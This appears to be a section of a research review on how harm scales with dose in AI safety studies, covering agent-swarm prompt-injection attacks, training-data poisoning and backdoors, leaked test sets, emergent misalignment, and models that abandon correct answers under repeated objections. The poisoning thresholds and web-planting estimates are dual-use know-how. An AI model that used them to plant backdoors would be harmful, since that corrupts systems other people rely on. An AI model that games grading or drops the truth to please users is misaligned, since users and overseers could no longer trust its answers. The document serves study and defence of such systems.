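The newest results come from attacks by teams of AI agents. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen agents at once on each of 100 scenarios, with a combined limit of 320 attempts per scenario. The agents tried to make the target model call a harmless but irrelevant tool, and they shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The table shows the results for the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini targets ran without their usual external defences.

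| Target | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The curves for the weakest targets had flattened by 150 attempts because attacks had already succeeded in almost every case. For Gemini 4 Argon, 21 of the 34 successes came after the 150th attempt. Its per-exposure failure rate was about 0.09% over the first 150 attempts and at least 0.16% over the rest. With so few successes, the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of levelling off. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate was about 0.7% in both periods.

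Attempts on one scenario can also help an attacker with the next. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker start with no stored strategies and keep what it learned from each success, it broke 95% of the scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts, compared with 65% without that memory. When an attacker carries lessons between scenarios, the number of attempts per scenario understates the dose.

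### When the first attempt is a good guide

The first attempt predicts the final risk fairly well when the attacker has few tries and revision adds little. IterInject found this pattern on AgentDojo, another set of tests for agents. Across four models, the benchmark's original injections succeeded in 22% of cases, and up to seven revisions per starting text raised this to 31%. The first attempt accounted for 70% of successes. On InjectAgent, however, the original injections succeeded in at most 4% of cases for any model, while the full attack succeeded in 33% to 90%. The two tests used different models to revise the text, so the difference in results may be due to the attacker's ability as well as the cases.

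An attacker's success rate on the first attempt can also be close to the rate after many attempts if the defence nearly always fails or nearly always holds in each case, because repetition then changes little. In a second experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues ran thirteen tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, with a warning in its prompt about injected instructions. They calculated that an attacker using the most effective type of injection would succeed 77% of the time on the first try and 85% of the time within ten tries. But they calculated the second figure by compounding each task's measured success rate, and each task had at most twelve attack runs for that defence. A task with a true rate of 5% has a better-than-even chance of showing no successes in twelve runs. It would then be counted as permanently safe, although an attacker given ten tries would succeed at least once 40% of the time. Some of the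 apparent plateau may therefore come from the small number of runs.

The first-attempt success rate understates the risk most when it is low, the attacker gets feedback, and the attack text was not written for the target. All three conditions held in *BrowseSafe++*, where success rates rose from 4% or less on the first attempt to a final 31% to 95%. One attacker's long series of failures is weak evidence about how a more capable attacker would do. With 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, three weaker Gemini models succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% when attacking itself.

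## How does harm grow with the amount of poisoned training data?

Poisoned training data can have almost no effect up to a certain amount and a large effect beyond it. In the largest experiment so far, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a working backdoor in any model, while 250 succeeded in models of every size. This threshold was in the number of documents, and it held even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Experiments disagree about the effect of adding clean data, which can weaken the poison, make no difference, or be what makes the poison work, depending on what the model is learning.

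### Seventy-two models and three doses

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal and a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which makes 72 models.

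The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, which is how unpredictable the words are. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size ended with increases of more than 200.

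The researchers took this measurement repeatedly during training, so each run also gives a dose-response curve. For the 7B and 13B models, the curve is S-shaped, with a threshold and a flat top. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, these models showed almost no effect until they had read about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Perplexity after the trigger then climbed steeply, reaching 450 to 600 by the time they had read 200 to 300. In the runs with 500 documents, it fluctuated after that and finished near 370, so the later documents did not increase the effect.

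The rise partway through training probably reflects how much poison the model had read rather than how far training had got. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the 7B and 13B models began to respond 55% to 60% of the way through training, after reading about 140 to 150 of them. With 500, they began to respond around 25% of the way through, after reading about 125. Doubling the poison roughly halved the time before the models responded, but they had read almost the same number of poisoned documents by then.

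The 600M model fits this pattern less well. With 250 poisoned documents, it did not respond until about 75% of the way through training, after it had seen nearly 190 of them, and its final increase of about 240 was roughly half that of the larger models. The required number of documents is therefore better described as near-constant than as constant.

### The same threshold as a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13B model was trained on. The table shows this percentage for each model at its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

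| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

The dose that failed in the 600M model was 0.0014% of the training data, nearly nine times the share that succeeded in the 13B model. A threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents separates the failures from the successes, but no single percentage does.

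The same result looks like extreme early saturation when the dose is plotted as a percentage of the training data, even though Souly and colleagues detected no effect from the first hundred documents. Earlier studies had often assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which for the 13B model would be about 155,000 documents. On an axis from 0% to 0.1%, the whole climb would fit into the first 1/500 of the width, so the curve would appear to jump straight up from zero and then stay flat. A drop ratio would be useless here, because 10% contamination would be more than 15 million documents.

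### What moves the threshold

To find out what else affects the required number, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its halfway point. This time the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. Models learn from data in batches, adjusting their parameters once per batch (a gradient step). The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples within a poisoned batch, from 10% to 50%, and how often poisoned batches appeared, from every step to every fifth step. Overall poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

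The one exception was that when poison was packed more densely into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total, though slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A batch of 1,024 examples with 512 poisoned ones still produces only one step, so much of the extra poison is wasted. In another of their tests, where batches consisted entirely of poison, the attack worked after four steps. Those steps used about 4,000 examples, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, although the two backdoors were different. If the hypothesis is right, the number of documents is a good measure of dose mainly because realistic poison is spread so thinly that each document usually falls in a separate step.

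The timing of the poison in pretraining mattered little. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to install the backdoor whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, by amounts that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues could not determine what explained the differences.

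They found that success in fine-tuning also depended on the number of poisoned examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. The number needed was 20 at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

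The position of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Poisoned examples at the beginning had mostly lost their effect by the end, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant, but failed if the learning rate had shrunk by then. Twenty poisoned examples could install a backdoor at the start but not at the end, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

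Their fitted curve for GPT-3.5-turbo shows how weak the dependence on clean data is. It gives the attack success rate as

(2/n) raised to the power 0.9ᵝ,

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the rate is 2/n, which is almost zero. Each poisoned example then shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and the rate moves towards 1. For a dataset of 1,000, the formula gives 11% at 10 poisoned examples, 47% at 20, 77% at 30 and 91% at 40, so the second ten examples add about three times as much as the first ten. A hundred times more data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The absolute numbers are less reliable. The formula as printed reaches 80% at about 32 examples rather than the measured 50 to 90, probably because of rounding in the 0.9, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit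 about as well.

### Does a constant count hold for larger models and worse behaviour?

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay nearly constant as models grow if two effects cancel. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but they are also trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) give evidence for the first effect in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data, though the Gemma-2 family showed the reverse. If the two effects do cancel, the number of poisoned documents needed would fall when only the model grew and rise when only the data grew. The fine-tuning results in which clean data increased a hundredfold and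 model size stayed fixed are evidence against much dilution.

The shares Bowen and colleagues tested correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 harmful examples. The number and share of harmful examples rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that small doses can be enough for some behaviours. GPT-4o refused 94% of a set of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 4% after training on data that was 2% harmful. A coding backdoor was harder to teach. Most of the GPT models did not learn it at any of these doses, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at 2%.

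*SilentCall* (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, using a more practical attack, a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool it should not. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, the researchers varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Whether it was installed depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, so two runs with identical data could differ in whether the backdoor was installed. Averaging over seeds would turn these jumps into a smooth slope. The benign data kept the behaviour tied to its trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

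Nobody has shown that 250 documents would plant a dangerous behaviour in a leading model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that Souly and colleagues trained their models to write gibberish rather than steal data, and that their largest model was far smaller than the frontier systems of the time. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more data.

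They also did not test realistic post-training, the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant. In small simulations, further fine-tuning against the unwanted behaviour cut the backdoor's success to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, reports a backdoor that survived post-training. In a 4B model with 0.1% of its 100 billion training tokens poisoned, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries in 0.2% of cases straight after pretraining, 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and 20% after two further stages of training. Presumably the attack rarely worked at first because the raw model could not yet act as an agent, so there was no behaviour for the backdoor to change. The result comes from one seed and a dose some 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment, so it does not show that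 a backdoor from a small dose would survive.

The work needed to get a fixed number of poisoned documents into a training set also depends on how much planted text gets through. Most never does, because crawlers miss it or filters discard it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final data. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

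### Leaked test questions and the dilution of a dose

Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, which inflates the model's score and misleads anyone who relies on it. The dose is the number of copies of the test in the training data, or the test's share of the training tokens. Researchers have repeatedly found that adding clean data reduces the effect.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to their maximum. Scores fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned any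 mathematics.

Whether this looks like another threshold depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded the models' loss on the correct solutions, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. A single copy lowered almost every model's loss below the minimum they estimated for any amount of clean training. This clear effect didn't show up in the score because a model earns a point only if it completes a whole solution without an error. Similarly, in many-shot prompting, the probability of the target response rises steadily, while the success rate appears to rise only later.

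These doses are also much larger than they look from the number of copies. The test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 20% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's. Even one copy is about 0.02% of the largest model's training data, over a hundred times the share that planted a backdoor in the 13B model.

When Schaeffer and colleagues trained the contaminated models for longer on fresh text, up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the benefit of the leak shrank. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025) reports that, in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, a small leak inflates scores at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of data to parameters. With enough additional training data, however, a model can forget even 144 exposures to a test question. Developers usually train their leading models well past that ratio, so a leak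 that distorts the results of a small experiment might barely affect a real product.

In a NeurIPS workshop paper, *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why the same kind of test-set leak can have a large effect in some cases and a negligible one in others. They propose that memorisation depends on the model's number of parameters (its capacity) and on how much memorising the test would reduce the overall training loss (its incentive). They then fit dose-response curves in which the dose is the test's share of the training tokens and the response also varies with model size.

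Adding fresh text to the training data reduces the benefit of memorising the test. For a rough calculation, suppose that memorising the test lowers the loss on each of its tokens by 3.6, about what Schaeffer and colleagues' clean estimate implies. If the test is 2% of the data, memorising it lowers the average loss by 0.07. If the developer adds fresh text until the data is 16 times as large, keeping the same number of copies of the test, the reduction falls to 0.0045. The model then gains more from using its limited capacity for something else.

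The results in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) fit both parts of this account. An 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was more sensitive to small numbers of duplicates than one trained on 500 billion, though the latter still responded strongly to moderate and high doses. A 1B model trained on 500 billion tokens showed large effects only at high doses. The low-dose results are less certain, because differences in question difficulty could produce an effect as large as the one at four copies.

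### Why does the count matter for backdoors and the share for leaked tests?

Part of the disagreement may come from how much clean text each experiment mixed with the harmful data. When training models from scratch, Souly and colleagues used at most twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. At that ratio, leaked test data also has a strong effect, which fades only with much more clean training. Nobody has reported whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough in a model trained on 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

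The models were also learning very different things. The gibberish backdoor is a single short rule that every poisoned document teaches, while a test set is thousands of separate solutions that the model has to store word for word, which takes capacity. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to change how the model responds to the trigger, whereas ordinary mathematical text may gradually overwrite a memorised solution. These differences would explain why clean data weakens the effect of the test set but hardly affects the backdoor. This is an inference, since no experiment has planted both in the same model and varied the amount of clean data.

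The type of training also matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a study of preference data, the human judgements that developers use to train assistants. In that study, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to plant a general backdoor. In another study, a model picked up a hidden bias from a teacher model's outputs, and replacing a quarter of the data with outputs from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect.

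### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke and colleagues found that adding ordinary data strengthened the effect of the poisoned data instead of diluting it. They instructed a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a certain name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German, with or without the name. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts without the name, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

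Adding more poisoned lists did not make up for the lack of clean ones. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists alone produced at most 4% German answers. The extra training time did not explain the result either, since training on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German answers.

They also held the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to 0% when all of it was. A laboratory that tested only fully poisoned data, the highest possible dose, would conclude that the poison was harmless.

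Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on the poisoned data links the German trait to the task rather than the trigger. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together in that data, so it doesn't show which one goes with the trait. The trait becomes linked to the task because the task is more prominent and requires a smaller change to the parameters. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear there. Clean examples present the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only feature that can explain it. Clarke and colleagues point out that the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning makes a similar prediction. If a bell and a light together signal food, and the bell then sounds alone with no food, the animal's association between the light and food can strengthen.

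In their mathematical version, the share L of the trait that passes to the student in conversations with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where P is the number of poisoned examples, C the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with P = 5,000 and q = 1, the formula gives 3% with no clean examples, 37% with 1,000, 69% with 10,000 and 76% with 100,000. This is a saturating curve whose dose is clean data. The ceiling, 1/(1 + c/P), depends only on the number of poisoned examples, so no amount of clean data can make up for having too few of them.

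The experiments support that last point. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. The formula is less accurate on the details. At a fixed total and q = 1, it puts the peak near 50% poison, not 30%. It also cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. The effect also weakened again at extreme dilution, once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

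Clarke and colleagues found the pattern in several other settings. A small classifier of handwritten digits misread 9.8% of marked test digits when trained only on poisoned digits, and 60.5% when the training data also included clean digits of the same kinds. When the poison was examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, the result was weaker but more worrying. With the system prompt used alongside those examples in training, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to human interests) when all 970 training examples were poisoned, and 15.7% when 20% were. The rate was 4.3% for a model without this training.

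The poison worked only when some of the clean data resembled it. Replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers, and replacing all of them brought it to zero. A single rule about dilution therefore can't cover every kind of clean data. This may also affect how we read the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, who matched every harmful request containing a trigger with one without it that the model refused. The number of refused requests grew in step with the poison, so their curves show the effect of the two together, and poison alone might have behaved differently.

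All the language-model results come from fine-tuning small models, mostly with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining.

### Broad misalignment that arrives late

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Each training example counts as a dose, and researchers can measure two responses, the narrow behavior and the broad harm.

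In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and tested them at intervals with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power. To isolate the effect of the insecurity, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both of their runs, and three others did in one run. For each affected run, the table gives the last point at which the researchers found no significant misalignment, and how much of the coding habit the model had learned by then. Each training step used 128 examples.

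| Model and run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Examples seen | Share of the narrow habit learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | about 1,000 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | about 1,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | about 3,100 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | about 1,500 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | about 3,600 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | about 4,100 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | about 4,600 | 99% |

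DeepSeek-V3.1 learned nearly all of the narrow habit in the first fifth of training and became broadly misaligned over the other four fifths. At the same doses, the habit followed a curve that saturates early, while the misalignment followed a threshold curve. Stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the habit in five of the seven runs.

A finding of "no significant misalignment" doesn't rule out a small early increase, which a test with 720 answers could miss. The apparent threshold may therefore be partly a limit of the measurement. As with the backdoors, the dose depends on how far each example moves the model as well as on the number of examples. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o again with a learning rate of 3% of the default, it kept 98% of the narrow habit and lost 76% of the misalignment.

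Whether harm appears late depends on the subject of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. Giving dangerous medical advice is close to what the misalignment test measures, so the harm did not have to spread far. Untruthfulness, which is further from the training material, still tended to appear late. Harm also began early in some insecure-code runs, including one in which truthfulness began to decline when the model had learned just 6% of the habit.

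*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about any such timing. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment jumped soon after the risky training began, and about 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, since further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again and most of the apparent rapid cure disappeared, so the original curve had largely reflected the length of the answers.

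## Does a user's first objection do most of the work?

The first objection often causes most of the failures in small and older language models, but in the leading models of 2026, later objections together cause more than the first. When a simulated user objected up to 24 times, the first objection caused less than half of the failures in every commercial model tested, and no more than 30% on questions of fact.

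### One challenge

In the FlipFlop test, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged each answer once. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. GPT-4 gave up 10% of its correct answers, and Claude 1.3 gave up 60%. The wording of the challenge mattered almost as much as the model. The least effective of five challenges changed 24% of answers, and the most effective, which only added a few words of disagreement, changed 57%.

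Some of those answers would have changed without an objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared each objection with a control that only asked for the answer again. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers in the control. The FlipFlop test had no such control, so the 46% probably overstates the effect of the challenge.

A test with one challenge measures how much harm the first challenge does, but not how much further challenges would add, unless the first does so much that little further harm is possible. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the user replied by suggesting a particular wrong option, the models that had been trained as assistants switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions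 they had answered correctly. The OLMo-2 assistants switched on every question where they had held their answer most firmly. For those models, one objection that names a wrong option does nearly all the harm that repeated objections could do.

### The first multi-turn tests

In 2025, researchers began to vary the number of objections. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy after one, three and seven scripted follow-ups. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% after one piece of critical feedback, 6% after three and 5% after seven. Accuracy fell 23 points over the second and third follow-ups, but only one point over the next four, because it was already close to zero. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the follow-ups had moved the model away from correct answers. These figures start after the first follow-up, so they do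 not show how much harm it did. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% by the seventh follow-up, and GPT-4o-mini's from 49% to 27%.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which tests models in five-turn conversations with up to four objections. Its main measure is the turn of flip, the average number of turns before a model abandons the expected position. A model that never abandons it scores 5. GPT-4o scored 4.67 when defending an assigned position in a debate, 2.92 on questions with a false premise, and 1.23 on questions that assumed a stereotype.

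The average turn of flip does not determine the shape of the curve. It would be 2.5 if half of a model's conversations failed at the first turn and the other half never failed, which is a curve that saturates immediately. It would also be 2.5 if every conversation failed around the middle, which is a threshold curve. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of whether models yield to pressure from patients, also defines a failure rate, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe agreement, which would distinguish the two cases.

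In two of the three SYCON-Bench scenarios, the script also changes tactics at each turn, so a jump at the fourth turn could come from the tactic rather than the number of objections. The debate scenario avoids this problem because the user sends the same message every time. When Qwen2.5-7B began a debate by defending its position, it still defended it after the first objection only 15% of the time. The figure was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, 99% for Llama-3.3-70B and 100% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-14B still had a turn of flip of only 3.65, so most of its reversals came after later objections.

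### Up to 24 objections

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended two of these scenarios to 25 turns. It used 100 questions with false presuppositions, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 "unethical queries", which ask for advice while taking a stereotype for granted. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely believes the false claim. It read each reply and wrote a one-sentence objection. It was instructed never to concede and to add something new every time.

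The conversation ended when the model collapsed or reached turn 25. A model counted as collapsed only if it asserted the false claim in its own voice, as a general truth and without conditions. Apologising, no longer mentioning the correct fact or agreeing "for the sake of argument" did not count. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also judged the replies, so its own results may be biased. A human who labelled 100 of the replies agreed with it on 88%.

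The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by each turn. The figures in brackets give the collapse rate within each block of five turns, among conversations that had not collapsed before the block began.

| Scenario and model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% (51%) | 93% (86%) | 96% (43%) | 97% (25%) | 97% (0%) |
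| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% (50%) | 76% (52%) | 85% (38%) | 90% (33%) | 92% (20%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% (42%) | 62% (34%) | 70% (21%) | 72% (7%) | 74% (7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% (25%) | 45% (27%) | 53% (15%) | 58% (11%) | 65% (17%) |
| Unethical queries | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% (41%) | 54% (22%) | 57% (7%) | 60% (7%) | 62% (5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% (30%) | 46% (23%) | 49% (6%) | 52% (6%) | 55% (6%) |
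| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% (9%) | 15% (7%) | 18% (4%) | 20% (2%) | 21% (1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% (0%) | 10% (10%) | 12% (2%) | 18% (7%) | 20% (2%) |

The first block is not quite comparable with the others. Turn 1 is the original question, so the block has four objections rather than five. On false presuppositions, the models also got some questions wrong at turn 1, before any objection. Tang and colleagues call this ignorance but include it in the collapse rate. These errors account for 8 of DeepSeek's conversations, 6 of Gemini's, 3 of Claude's and 2 of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

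Without those two, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 23 of 98 conversations over the first four objections, or about 6.5% of the remaining conversations per objection. The rate was about the same over the next five objections, at about 6%, and fell to between 2% and 4% only after that. Gemini's rate on false presuppositions more than doubled, from about 15% per objection in the first block to 32% in the second. On unethical queries, GPT-5.6 Terra withstood the first four objections in all 100 conversations, then collapsed in 10 over the next five. This difference is too large to put down to chance and looks like a threshold.

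These blocks do not isolate the first objection, but another published figure limits how many collapses it can have caused. Tang and colleagues give the average turn of collapse within the first five turns, counting every conversation that survives as 5. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false presuppositions, the average is 4.6, so the 100 conversations together fell about 40 turns short of the maximum, or at most 45 allowing for rounding. The two cases of ignorance account for 8 of those turns, leaving at most 37. A collapse at turn 2, right after the first objection, adds 3 turns to the shortfall, so at most 12 of the 63 collapses that objections caused can have happened then.

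The same calculation gives at most 20 of 91 for Gemini, 21 of 71 for Claude and 24 of 84 for DeepSeek. On unethical queries, the upper limits are 28 of 62 for Gemini, 18 of 55 for DeepSeek, 5 of 21 for Claude and none of 20 for GPT-5.6 Terra. All of these are less than half, so the first objection did not cause most of the harm in any of these cases, though in most of them it may still have caused more than any other single objection.

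The falling rates after turn 10 may only mean that the easiest cases had already collapsed, or that the simulated user was running out of good arguments. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) met a similar problem in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, which analysed nine models under up to eight follow-ups. A sharp change of direction between two consecutive messages raised the risk of failure, but a large total change over the conversation was associated with lower risk. They suggest that the models adapt. However, only long conversations can accumulate a lot of change, and those are likely to be the ones in which the model was harder to sway from the start.

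A shorter test would have made GPT-5.6 Terra look more robust than Claude Sonnet 5 on unethical queries. After five turns, Terra had collapsed in no conversations and Sonnet in nine. After 25 turns, the totals were 20 and 21.

These curves also leave out much partial yielding because the definition of collapse is strict. GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed in 35 of the false-presupposition conversations, but in 21 of those 35, at least one reply dropped the correct fact and mostly validated the user. On unethical queries, Gemini gave discriminatory advice in 16 of the 38 conversations that count as successful resistance.

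### Repeating an objection or adapting it

Four objections can do very different amounts of harm depending on how they are written. Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive simulated user with the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench and retested DeepSeek V4 Pro on false presuppositions. The model collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations, compared with 50% under the full method. If about 8 percentage points of each figure come from ignorance at turn 1, as in the main run, the adaptive objections did more than three times as much harm as the scripted ones.

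The researchers also weakened the simulated user in two other ways. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, the collapse rate was almost unchanged at turn 5 (46%) but much lower at turn 25 (75% instead of 92%). When Sonnet 5 played the user with only four tactics instead of 24, the rate was 33% at turn 5 and 81% at turn 25. A capable user therefore seems to matter most later in the conversation, when a weaker one may run out of effective replies.

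*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, compares scripted and adaptive pressure over ten challenges. Nine models acted as judges, for example deciding whether a text was toxic, and then faced challenges to their verdicts. They gave a yes/no verdict in one version and a score from 1 to 5 in the other, where a change counted only if the score moved by at least two points.

| Type of challenge | Yes/no verdicts changed after 1 | After 10 | First challenge's share | Scores changed after 1 | After 10 | First challenge's share |
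|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 52% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 4% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 81% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 58% |
| Claim of authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 83% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Claim that others disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 74% | 22.0% | 39.6% | 56% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 56% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 23% |

With yes/no verdicts and a scripted counterargument, the first challenge had about four fifths of the effect of ten. Averaged over the yes/no and five-point formats, the three mildest scripts had almost no further effect after the second challenge, but an adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts up to the tenth. The format also mattered. On the five-point scale, a score can slip by one point without counting as a change, so the scale may have hidden some of the early effect, much as scores on leaked test questions hid a gradual rise in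 memorisation.

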